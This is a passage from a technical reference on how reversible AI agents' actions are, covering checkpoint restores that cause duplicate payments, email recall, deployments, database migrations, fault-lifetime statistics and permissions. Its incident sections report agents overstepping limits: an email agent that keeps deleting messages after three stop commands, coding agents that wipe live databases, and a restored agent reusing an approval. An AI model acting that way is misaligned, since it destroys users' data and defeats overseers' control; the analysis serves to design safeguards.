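Many agent programs save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state that they can restore after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier state but doesn't undo any payment it has made since. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the agent may then pay again.

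In one example, a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a random reference number and the bank makes the transfer. The agent then requests a receipt from a service that Bob controls, and a malformed reply crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it makes another with a new reference number. The bank looks for duplicates by comparing reference numbers, finds no match and sends Bob a second $500.

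Banks' duplicate checks work for ordinary programs because they can repeat a request exactly. But a language model writes the request again from scratch, and small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can change its output even at the most predictable setting.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, a coding agent, running the Qwen3-32B model and connected to a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Ten trials is a small number, but a true rate below 74% would produce ten out of ten less than 5% of the time. The test covered one model in one set-up, with a crash at the worst moment, so it doesn't show how often real agents pay twice. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated actions or related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including repeated charges in one and resent emails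 in another.

A restore can also bring back a used approval. In another test, a manager approved deleting one customer's data, and an employee then rewound the agent and used the same approval to delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the approval's signature, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used approvals.

For payments, too, the record that prevents a repeat has to survive the restore. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) reproduced the double payment in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, and attributed it partly to the lack of a stable identifier. If ordinary code created the reference number from the approved invoice, a restored agent would send the same number and the bank could recognise it.

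ACRFence is a proposed fix that would log every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. It would return the old result for a repeat and block a call that differed in substance, such as one with a new recipient, until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues haven't tested this, and the second model could make mistakes, such as treating a genuine second payment of $500 to Bob as a repeat. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tests how five frameworks resume and provides a working repair for the part that saves and loads checkpoints.

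A double payment can also take longer to notice. The restored agent's history shows only one payment, so a person has to find the other in the bank's records, where the two have different reference numbers and each looks legitimate. Nacha allows reversals of duplicate payments within five days, but a bookkeeper who checks once a month will usually miss that deadline.

### Data on how long errors go unnoticed

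A company can take $W$ from the rules, as long as it also records the grounds and the starting date. $D$ and $N$ have to come from records of real errors, but public figures mostly give the number of disputes, not their timing. Elavon's guide, for example, reports that counterfeit-card fraud accounted for 1.24% of all chargebacks in 2024 and 2.37% of those on Visa cards. Visa uses transaction and dispute data from around the world in the tools it offers to banks. A search found no published distribution of the time between a payment and the discovery that it was wrong.

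Even if the networks released their dispute records, these would make $N$ look shorter than it is, because they mostly leave out errors that companies discover after the dispute deadline.

A company's own reconciliation records are better for this purpose, because a bookkeeper records an error whether or not the bank can still reverse it, though they omit errors that nobody finds. The company would also need to record how often a timely reversal request succeeds. With weekly checks, it could request a reversal in time for 86% of the wrong ACH payments in the earlier example. If, hypothetically, receiving banks returned the money in 60% of those cases, the company would recover about 51% of its wrong payments.

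## Emails

Published schemes differ on whether a sent email can be undone. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi, like Anthropic, treat an email to a customer as irreversible. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) also classes sending an email as irreversible, because the software running the agent can't restore the earlier state by itself.

These ratings apply to different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Metere rates the delivery, after which the sender has no control over the recipient's copy. Waghmare and Sufi rate what the recipient knows, which doesn't change when the copy disappears. Zhai and colleagues rate the practical consequence by asking whether a correction leads to an acceptable result, though they accept that no planner can unsend a delivered email. Anthropic doesn't explain which of these makes the example in its article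 irreversible.

Whether the timing of an email's effects or their reversibility matters more depends on the message. A correction can fix a wrong price if it arrives before the customer orders, but it doesn't help if the agent has sent the customer another person's medical results.

### Undo send and recall

Some email programs hold a message briefly before sending it, so that the user can cancel it. When Google introduced Undo Send in Gmail, the feature held each message for five seconds. Leggett (2009), in *New in Labs*, explained that Undo Send "can't pull back an email that's already gone". If the browser crashed during that time, Gmail still sent the message. According to Levine (2023), in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, the default is still five seconds, but users can choose 10, 20 or 30. Microsoft's *Recall an Outlook email message* describes a similar hold of 5 or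 10 seconds for personal accounts.

During the hold, the message is still a draft, so cancelling it fully reverses the action. A person who notices a missing attachment just after clicking "Send" has enough time to cancel it. An agent working alone usually has nobody watching, so it would need a much longer hold, perhaps an hour, and someone to check the queue. The recipient can't point out a mistake in a message that hasn't arrived, so if nobody on the sender's side reads the queue, the hold only delays the mistake.

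The second feature, recall, works after delivery. In Microsoft's Exchange Online, the email service behind most business Outlook accounts, a recall request permanently deletes the message from the recipient's mailbox. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* says that recall also deletes messages the recipient has already read, unless an administrator turns that option off, and that the system keeps trying for up to 24 hours. Copies the recipient forwarded by hand are not deleted. By default, senders can recall messages up to 365 days old, according to Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024), and the recipient gets no notice.

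Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reports an average success rate above 90% among the company's own employees, compared with 40% for the older version. A recall counts as successful if the message disappears from the mailbox, even if the recipient has already read it. The recovery window $W$ is a year for removing the message, but only lasts until the recipient opens it for keeping them from learning what it says.

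For years, recall worked only when the sender and recipient belonged to the same organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announces recall between organisations that use Microsoft 365, which Microsoft listed as rolling out in August. This feature is off by default, and a recall succeeds only if an administrator at the recipient's organisation has put the sender's organisation on an approved list. Otherwise, the sender gets a notice that the recall isn't permitted, according to Petri's *Exchange Online to Add Cross-Tenant Message Recall with Admin-Controlled Trust*.

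Whether an agent can withdraw an email to a customer depends on a setting in the customer's system. A register of tools can't record that setting, because the agent uses the same tool to email every customer. The agent's operator could keep a list of partners that have agreed to accept recalls, and treat all other outside mail as final.

### How soon people reply

The largest study of reply times, *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015), measured replies between 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users. The most common reply time was two minutes, half of the replies came within 47 minutes, and more than 90% came within a day. The mean was about 19 hours because a small share of replies took very long. The median reply time was 28 minutes from phones and 62 minutes from desktop computers. Replies took longer when messages arrived at night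 or at the weekend.

These figures overstate how quickly people reply to email. The study included only pairs who had exchanged at least five replies in each direction, which left out strangers and most first contacts between a company and a customer. It also timed only the messages that got a reply. Users replied to about 25% of their mail on quiet days and to less than 5% on days when they received around 100 messages.

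Suppose a customer replies to a quarter of all messages, at the speeds in the Yahoo data. Then 12.5% of messages have a reply after 47 minutes, at least 22.5% have one after a day, and 75% never get a reply. An email with a wrong price may get more replies than average, but an agent that hears nothing for a day can't conclude that the message was correct or that nobody has read it.

Reply time also differs from reading time. Sarrafzadeh, Awadallah and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior*, studied the logs of a popular email program and found that about 10% of messages led to a reply or a forward. In 26% of those cases, the user read the message first and came back to it later. They also interviewed 15 Microsoft employees, some of whom dealt with an email by phoning, visiting the sender or starting a new message. A study of replies would miss these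 responses, as well as a customer who reads the wrong price at 9:05, orders through the website at 9:20 and never writes back.

### Read, acted on, disputed

An email can have three separate delays: until someone reads it, until someone acts on it, and until someone disputes what it promised. A correction works best before the recipient acts, but the sender may learn of the mistake only from the dispute.

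*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, gives dates for a mistaken promise made by a chatbot on the airline's website. A company could as easily make such a promise by email. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot said that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued their ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip.

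| Date | Event | Days since the chatbot's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2022 | The chatbot makes the statement, and Moffatt books a flight to Toronto | 0 |
| 16 November 2022 | Moffatt books the flight home | 5 |
| 17 November 2022 | Moffatt applies for the refund | 6 |
| 8 February 2023 | Air Canada admits that the chatbot used "misleading words" | 89 |
| 14 February 2024 | The tribunal orders Air Canada to pay C$812.02 | 460 |

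Moffatt read the statement at once and acted on it the same day. Only a correction within hours could have prevented the first purchase. Unless Air Canada was checking the chatbot's conversations, its first evidence of the mistake was the refund application six days later, after Moffatt had bought both tickets. So $D$ was longer than $W$, and even an instant response to the application would have come too late.

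The delay could have been longer. The chatbot had given customers 90 days to apply, so another traveller might have waited almost three months before asking for the money. The wording of an agent's promise partly determines $D$. An offer of free repairs for five years could go unnoticed until something breaks.

The ruling also shows a limit to compensating for a message with a correction. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there. The tribunal replied that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. A correction that the customer never opens would probably do no better than that link.

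The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees. A small payment could compensate for the mistake, but Moffatt had to wait 15 months and go through an outside process to get it.

### Deleting is often easier to undo

Deleting an email is easier to undo than sending one. The sender of a wrong message may have 30 seconds to stop it, while the owner of a deleted message has weeks to get it back. Gmail users can restore a deleted message from the Trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. In an organisation's account, administrators then have another 25 days to restore it. Emptying the Trash by hand ends the user's 30 days early. Discarding a draft is final, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, so an agent that discards one draft can do more lasting damage than one that moves a whole inbox to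 the Trash.

In February 2026 an agent did roughly the second of these to Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as a director of alignment and safety research at Meta. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. In posts that Willison (2026) quotes, she explained that her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction when it did so. The agent then began clearing out old messages. Yue told it to stop three times from her phone between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

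The messages were probably recoverable. A screenshot shows the agent planning to "trash" everything in the inbox older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. The posts don't mention whether Yue restored them, and accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Yue noticed the mistake within minutes, and if the agent did use the Trash, she had a month to undo it. If the agent had been sending emails instead, she couldn't have undone any that went out while she was running to the computer.

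Yue noticed quickly because she was watching. Deleted emails can be recovered for a long time, but it can take even longer for anyone to miss an old message. Suppose an agent quietly deletes a two-year-old email containing the warranty for a boiler. Nobody looks for it until the boiler breaks five months later, and by then both the 30 days and the administrators' extra 25 have passed.

### One message, four audiences

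Suppose an agent at a software company writes in an email, "From 1 June, the standard plan will cost $40 a month per user," when the correct price is $45. Someone notices the error 164 minutes later and responds immediately. In Kooti and colleagues' data, about two-thirds of replies had arrived within that time. Anyone who has replied has read the message, and others will have read it without replying.

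The table shows ratings for the same sentence emailed to four audiences. The customer has ten users, and the public list has 2,000 subscribers and an open archive.

| Audience | Delivery | Knowledge | Commercial consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet (an internal draft) | Reversible, because the agent hasn't sent it | Reversible, because nobody has read it | None |
| A colleague | Usually reversible by recall | Irreversible once read | Compensable, because the colleague can use the correct price |
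| A customer | Irreversible, unless the customer's organisation accepts recalls | Irreversible once read | Compensable, at a cost of up to $600 |
| A public mailing list | Irreversible | Irreversible | Compensable only if the company can limit the cost |

The company would lose $600 by honouring the lower price for the customer's ten users for a year ($5 × 10 × 12), though it could lose less if the customer accepts a correction. If 5% of the public list's subscribers, or 100 people, each bought one plan at $40, honouring the price for a year would cost $6,000 (100 × $5 × 12). The company can't know the total in advance, because people can also find the offer in the archive or receive it from a subscriber. It could limit the loss by announcing that the lower price applies only to orders placed before a certain date.

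Waghmare and Sufi's third requirement for exact restoration, that no outsider has seen the change, is also ambiguous in the colleague's case. If the agent acts for the company, the colleague is an insider and the message could be R1, but if it acts for one employee, the colleague is arguably an outsider and the message could be R4. An email's rating therefore has to state whose point of view it uses.

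The ratings in the table also depend on the email's content. If the message contained an employee's bank details instead of a price, the consequence in the colleague's row would no longer be compensable, because a correction can't make the colleague forget the details. The tool call contains both the address and the text, so a program or a reviewer can check them before the message is sent.

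## Code deployments

A rollback replaces a program with an earlier version. Most software teams keep their old versions, so they can usually restore one within minutes. But a rollback doesn't correct data the faulty version changed, recall messages it sent or remove copies other people have made.

Suppose that on 1 February an agent releases the faulty tax calculation described at the start of this reference, and engineers roll it back on 3 April, two days after the quarterly statements went out. New statements will be correct, but the database still contains two months of wrong amounts, which the engineers have to recalculate. Customers still have the wrong statements, and some have copied the figures into their own accounts. The rating "reversible" fits only the code, not the whole deployment. The stored amounts are probably compensable, but the company can't undo decisions customers have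 already made based on the wrong figures.

The faulty code can also spread. Many programs include components that other people wrote, and those components include others. When the author of a component publishes a correction, each project that uses it has to adopt the new version. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025), a study of the Java components in the Maven repository, found that security flaws tended to last longer when more layers of components separated the flaw from the program.

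### Deleting a column

A *migration* is a change to the structure of a database. Suppose a shop asks an agent to replace the single address column in its customer table with separate columns for street, town and postcode. The quickest way has four steps:

1. Add the three new columns.
2. Split each address and copy the parts into them.
3. Delete the old column.
4. Release a version of the shop's program that uses the new columns.

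Some addresses, such as "Flat 2, The Old Mill, Bath", don't split neatly, and parcels start going astray. Rolling back the program makes every order fail, because the old version needs a column that no longer exists. Engineers can add the column again, but it will be empty. They can refill it by joining the three parts of each address, except where the split lost some of the text. Last night's backup has the original addresses but none of today's orders, so the engineers would have to load it into a second database and copy the addresses across without overwriting any that customers have changed since.

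A slower method, often called "expand and contract", keeps the old column until the team is confident in the new ones.

| Stage | What the team does | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds the new columns and leaves the old one alone | Delete the new columns |
| 2 | Releases a program that writes to old and new columns but reads only the old one | Return to the previous program |
| 3 | Splits the existing addresses and compares the results with the originals | Clear the new columns and split again |
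| 4 | Reads from the new columns but keeps writing to both | Read from the old column, which is still up to date |
| 5 | Stops writing to the old column | Copy recent changes into the old column first |
| 6 | Saves a copy of the old column and deletes it | Restore the copy, then add every change since stage 5 |

During stage 4, the recovery window $W$ stays open for as long as the team likes. It starts to close at stage 5, when the old column stops receiving new addresses, even though nobody has deleted anything yet. An approval rule triggered only by delete commands would therefore require permission too late.

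The length of stage 4 should depend on the delay to observable effect, $D$. A customer who orders every week will soon report a missing parcel, but one who orders only at Christmas may not notice a wrong address for a year. Few teams would keep both columns that long, so the comparison in stage 3 is a better solution. If a program joins the three parts and checks the result against the original address, most mistakes show up in minutes, before anyone posts a parcel.

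### The July 2026 database reset

In late July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model working as a coding agent, had wiped the live database of a personal website within about ten minutes. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest report in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. It's my fault").

The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages. They had connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted on Supabase, and allowed it to read the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content by itself.

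The agent used Prisma, a program for managing migrations. Its `migrate diff` command compares two descriptions of a database and lists the differences. The command may need a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds by replaying the project's saved migrations. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the live database and started rebuilding it from an out-of-date folder of migrations.

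A few minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. The reset had affected all 22 tables, which held almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and the site's users, reviews and likes. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, no longer existed because the old migrations didn't include them.

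Backups and copies stored elsewhere saved much of the content, but the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which dates the reset to 28 July, also says the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Both accounts rely on the developer's post, and neither says exactly what was permanently lost.

Here $D + N + R$ was a matter of minutes, partly because the agent reported its own mistake. A fast response made little difference because the command itself had emptied the tables. Recovering the data depended on what somebody had saved beforehand. If a database is backed up every 24 hours, a reset at a random moment loses 12 hours of changes on average, and up to 24. A rating for a database command should therefore include the age of the latest backup and whether anyone has tested restoring it. The backups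 also have to survive the command. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes an earlier case in which the owner needed the hosting company's help to get the data back, which took about a day.

A register that rated commands by name alone would probably have let this one run without approval, because a comparison normally changes nothing. The danger came from one argument, the address of the shadow database. A short program could have checked that address against a list of live databases and refused to run the command. Antipov also recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default and a person's confirmation before any command that changes a database's structure.

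### Releasing to a few users first

In a gradual release, a team gives a new version to a small share of users, often 1%, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage, but it can delay the first complaint.

Suppose a shop handles 200,000 orders a day, and a new version of its code overcharges one order in 500. One in ten overcharged customers complains, and the team needs a day after the first complaint to find the cause and roll back the release.

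| | Released to everyone | Released to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders per day | 400 | 4 |
| Average wait for the first complaint | 36 minutes | 2.5 days |
| Wrong orders before the first complaint | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong orders during the following day | 400 | 4 |
| Total | 410 | 14 |

On average, ten customers are overcharged before the first complaint, whether the company releases the change to everyone at once or to some customers first. Releasing to some customers first means fewer are overcharged while the team responds to the complaint. If the company waits only one day before extending the release to everyone, it will often do so before anybody has complained.

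For some faults, though, a gradual release shortens $D$. If 0.5% of payments normally fail and the new version raises this to 0.7%, staff looking at the overall figure may mistake the increase for normal daily variation. If only 10% of customers have the new version, staff can compare its failure rate with the old version's at the same hour.

Running the new code on old data can shorten $D$ much more. If engineers had recalculated last quarter's tax with the new version and compared the results with the old ones, they would have found the error in an afternoon instead of at the end of the quarter.

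A *feature switch* lets a team install new code but leave it turned off. The team can then turn it on for a few customers, and off again in seconds, without releasing another version. This mainly shortens the response time, $R$. It also keeps $W$ open, as long as the old code remains in place and can read the data the new code writes. Like a rollback, a switch has no effect on data or messages already sent.

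### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

A reused switch helped cause one of the most expensive software failures on record. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in an October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight began installing new software on its order-routing servers on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still had a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the switch that had once turned that function on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the switch set reached the eighth server, and the old function began sending trades into the market without stopping. Knight made more than 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

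Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This restored the old function on those servers, and new orders triggered it there too. A rollback is safe only if everything the program interacts with is still compatible with the older version, and in this case the incoming orders weren't.

Knight had installed the software over several days, but that didn't expose the fault because orders using the switch only began on 1 August. A gradual release can test only the parts of a program that people use during the release. From about 8 am that day, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight could have prevented the loss entirely by acting on them in the hour and a half or so before trading began at 9:30, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them in time.

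CrowdStrike, a security company, also withdrew a faulty update within hours, but repairs took much longer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers running its Falcon software an update that made them crash. Withdrawing the update 78 minutes later protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million had already received it.

Many of these computers crashed again whenever they started, before they could download a correction. Someone had to start each one in recovery mode and delete the faulty file, often after looking up the key to an encrypted disk. On 29 July, ten days after the update, CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. It also said it would release such updates gradually in future. If the update had reached only 1% of the same computers before CrowdStrike withdrew it, about 85,000 would have crashed.

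Security flaws usually take far longer to find. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimates how long flaws had been present in 11 open-source projects, including Linux and Firefox, before developers fixed them.

| | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike | Security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| From release to harm or repair | Up to five days until the first faulty trades | Almost immediate crashes | A median of 1,078 days until a fix |
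| Stopping the cause | 45 minutes after trading began | 78 minutes after the release | Each user has to install the fix |
| What remained | A loss of more than $460 million | Millions of computers that needed individual repair | Unpatched copies, and any data that attackers had taken |

### How long flaws stay in the code

Software has better records of delay than email or payments. Git and similar programs record the date of every change to the code. If a fix can be matched with the change that introduced the fault, the time between them is the fault's lifetime. This is roughly $D + N + R$, since it includes the time spent writing the fix.

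The difficult part is finding the change that introduced the fault. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated its date by taking a weighted average of when developers had last edited the lines in and around each fix. They tested this on 1,171 flaws whose original change other people had already identified. The errors for single flaws had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, but they mostly cancelled out, and the estimated average lifetime was only 117 days too long. The method is therefore useful for groups of flaws but not for individual ones.

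The flaws lasted 1,501 days on average, or about four years, but this varied widely by project. The average was 758 days in Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, and 3,169 days in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Within the projects that the researchers tested separately, the type of flaw made little difference. A delay rating for code changes would probably work better starting from the project's history than from the type of mistake.

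Severity ratings can't replace ratings of delay either. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no association between a flaw's severity score and its lifetime. The median lifetime was 2,115 days for "critical" flaws and 1,562 days for "low" ones.

Most of a flaw's lifetime passes before anyone knows about it. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 34 days from the first public sign of a flaw to its fix. The study left out fixes that took more than a year, so the real median is higher, but it is probably still a small part of the flaw's lifetime.

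Estimates for the same program can differ widely. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used the Linux convention of naming, in the description of a fix, the change that caused the problem. The table compares Qu's results with those of the other two Linux studies.

| Study of Linux | What it counts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu | All faults whose fix names the original change | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
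| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Published security flaws | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Przymus and colleagues | Published security flaws, counted again for each maintained version they affect | Not given for all versions together | 5.4 years |

Ordinary faults probably surface sooner because they disrupt normal use, while a security flaw may do nothing until someone exploits it. Lifetimes are longest when measured until a fix reaches each maintained version. The median was 2,677 days in version 5.4 and 1,112 in version 6.12, and the researchers conclude that newer versions get fixes sooner. Part of the gap may instead reflect the age of the code. Version 5.4 dates from 2019 and contains mostly older code, so a flaw fixed there today is likely to be several years old.

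One fault in Qu's data, a memory leak, lasted 19 years. A developer introduced it in 2006 while fixing something else, and the developer who fixed it in 2025 had to run one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes to reproduce it. For a fault like this, $D$ depends on how long the right conditions take to occur, which is hard to predict from the original change.

### Estimating delay when some faults are still hidden

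All these figures leave out faults that nobody has found yet, which tend to be the ones with the longest delays.

A simple example shows the size of the error. Suppose a release two years ago introduced many flaws whose lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four years. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that an exponential distribution fits their data well up to about 5,000 days. After two years, developers will have found $1 - e^{-2/4}$, or 39%, of the flaws. The average lifetime of those flaws is only 11 months, because none of them can have lasted more than two years. A team that averaged the lifetimes of the flaws it knew about would underestimate the true mean by a factor of more than four.

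Qu's data show this effect: faults introduced in 2010 lasted an average of 9.9 years, while those from 2022 lasted 0.8 years. No fault from 2022 could have lasted ten years by January 2026, though developers may also have become faster at finding faults. Qu suggests comparing the share of faults found within a year, which was 0% for 2010 and 69% for 2022. Even this comparison is doubtful. Developers rarely named the original change in their fixes before about 2013, so faults from 2010 that they fixed quickly would be missing from the data.

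Choosing faults by the year of the fix causes the opposite problem. When Qu looked only at fixes from 2025, the mean lifetime was 2.8 years instead of 2.1, because that year's fixes included many old faults. For the same reason, a better tool for finding faults can raise the average lifetime at first.

*Survival analysis* is a set of statistical methods for measuring the time until an event when some of the events haven't happened yet. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live after a treatment, including patients who are still alive when the study ends. Those patients are *censored*, which means the researchers know only that the patients survived for at least a certain time.

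A team should track releases rather than faults, because nobody can list faults that haven't been discovered. The event is the discovery of a fault in a release. A release with no known fault is censored at its current age or, if the team has replaced it, at its age when it was replaced.

Suppose an agent has made ten releases. People found faults in four of them, after 2, 10, 30 and 90 days. The other six have had no known faults after 5, 20, 20, 60, 120 and 150 days of use. The mean delay for the four faults is 33 days, but this leaves out the other six releases.

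The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses all ten. Let $t_k$ be the $k$-th day on which somebody finds a fault, $d_k$ the number of releases with a fault found that day, and $n_k$ the number that the team was still following just before then with no fault found. The estimated share of releases with no fault found by day $t_k$ is

$$S(t_k) = \frac{n_1 - d_1}{n_1} \times \frac{n_2 - d_2}{n_2} \times \dots \times \frac{n_k - d_k}{n_k}$$

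| Day | Releases still followed ($n_k$) | Faults found ($d_k$) | Calculation | Share with no fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 90% × 7/8 | 79% |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 79% × 4/5 | 63% |
| 90 | 3 | 1 | 63% × 2/3 | 42% |

By day 10, one release has had a fault and another has left the study after 5 days without one, so eight remain. Two more leave without a fault at 20 days and one at 60. The final estimate is that people will find a fault in 58% of releases within 90 days. Counting known faults gives a lower figure, 40%, because several releases are too new for a slow fault to have appeared.

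The result can help a team decide how long to keep rollback data. Three of the four known faults appeared within 30 days, which suggests a 30-day window would cover 75% of those that surface within 90 days. The survival estimate is that people find a fault in 37% of releases within 30 days and in 58% within 90, which lowers the window's coverage to 37/58, or 64%. The real share would be a little lower because recovery also takes time.

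These figures are very uncertain because they come from only ten releases, and the last step depends on just three of them. The method also assumes that releases that leave the study are just as likely to contain faults as the rest. If the team replaces suspicious releases early, the estimate will be too optimistic.

Published studies follow this approach only in part. In their work on Linux, Przymus and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier formula but excluded records without a fix date, which removes the unfixed flaws that the formula is designed to handle. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) kept unfixed flaws in its data but marked them as unpatched instead of censored. Neither method can account for undiscovered flaws.

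### Failed changes and AI-written code

DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed software teams about their releases for more than a decade. Its measures include the change failure rate, which is the share of deployments that fail, and the time it takes to recover from a failed one. In DORA's 2024 survey, the best of four groups had a failure rate of 5% and recovered in less than an hour. The weakest had a rate of 40% and took between a week and a month to recover.

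The groups in between didn't follow the same order, as the second-best had a failure rate of 20%, twice that of the third. According to RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, the change failure rate had never fitted well with DORA's other measures. DORA therefore added a rework rate, the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a problem in live use. This could capture more of the slow faults, such as a wrong tax figure that somebody corrects months after a seemingly successful deployment.

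DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed teams in June and July 2025, when 95% of respondents used AI. According to Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025*, teams that used AI more also released more software, but they had more failed changes, more rework and slower recovery. The DORA report expresses these effects in standard deviations, as DORA's lead told TechTarget, so they don't show how many extra deployments failed.

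Figures from software companies are more specific, but they don't cover AI-written and human-written code separately. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes 2026 data on 22,000 developers. Bugs per developer rose 54%, and incidents in live systems per code change rose 242.7%. The number of changes that went in without any review rose 31%. Less review could explain part of the increase in incidents even if the code was no worse.

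CircleCI (2026), which runs automated tests for software teams, reported that only 70.8% of attempts to add changes to a project's main version succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years. The typical team took 72 minutes to repair a failure, 13% longer than a year earlier. These failures are much less serious than Knight's or CrowdStrike's because most happen before the code reaches customers. A test that fails within minutes gives a very short $D$, so a lower success rate could partly mean that tests are catching more mistakes.

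*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports later CircleCI data. By August, success rates had recovered and teams were repairing failures faster, but the amount of unfinished work had grown.

A larger number of changes can make recovery harder even if each one is as reliable as before. A rollback also removes later work, so a team that goes from five changes a day to ten has to find faults twice as fast to avoid losing more work in each rollback. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, and the company expanded its rollback capacity, testing and monitoring in response, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

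## Permission changes

Permission changes are the hardest actions to rate. A new permission may have no visible effect until somebody uses it, which could take years. An administrator can withdraw access to a folder even faster than an engineer can roll back a release. This restores the folder's settings, but it doesn't undo any reading, copying or editing that people did in the meantime.

### The setting and what it allows

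In the opening example, the agent shared a folder of salary records with a colleague. That action needs two ratings, one for the sharing setting and one for what the setting allows the colleague to do.

| What the agent grants | Undoing the setting | Undoing what somebody did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the canteen menu | Seconds | Nothing to undo |
| Reading salary records | Seconds | Impossible once somebody has read them |
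| Editing a document with a version history | Seconds | Usually possible, but harder after other people's edits |
| Making payments | Seconds | Depends on the payment method |
| Adding administrators | Seconds | Somebody has to find every account that the new administrator created, and everything those accounts did |

A rating based only on the setting would treat the canteen menu and the power to add administrators alike.

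In some systems, nobody can withdraw a permission once it has been granted. CryptPad's *Revocation*, a design document for an encrypted document editor, explains that anyone who holds a document's encryption key generally has irrevocable access to its contents. One workaround is to copy the contents to a new location, share that location only with the people who should still have access, and destroy the original.

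Restoring lost data doesn't necessarily remove access either. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) ran 22 scripted mistakes against four database programs and then tested recovery. A minimum backup restored all the protected data. But one of the mistakes had created an account with full powers, and in MySQL and MariaDB that account still existed after the restore, because the backup covered the application's data but not the list of accounts.

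Grants also fit awkwardly into the inequality $D + N + R \le W$. If the aim is to prevent all harm, $W$ ends at the first misuse. When the misuse is also the first evidence that anything is wrong, $D$ is at least as long as $W$, and no response can be fast enough. The way out is to check the permission itself, which is visible as soon as the agent grants it. For an administrator who reviews a list of current permissions, $D$ is close to zero and the condition becomes

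$$N + R \le W$$

This works only if the administrator can tell from the list what each permission allows.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customers. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gives Railway's in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

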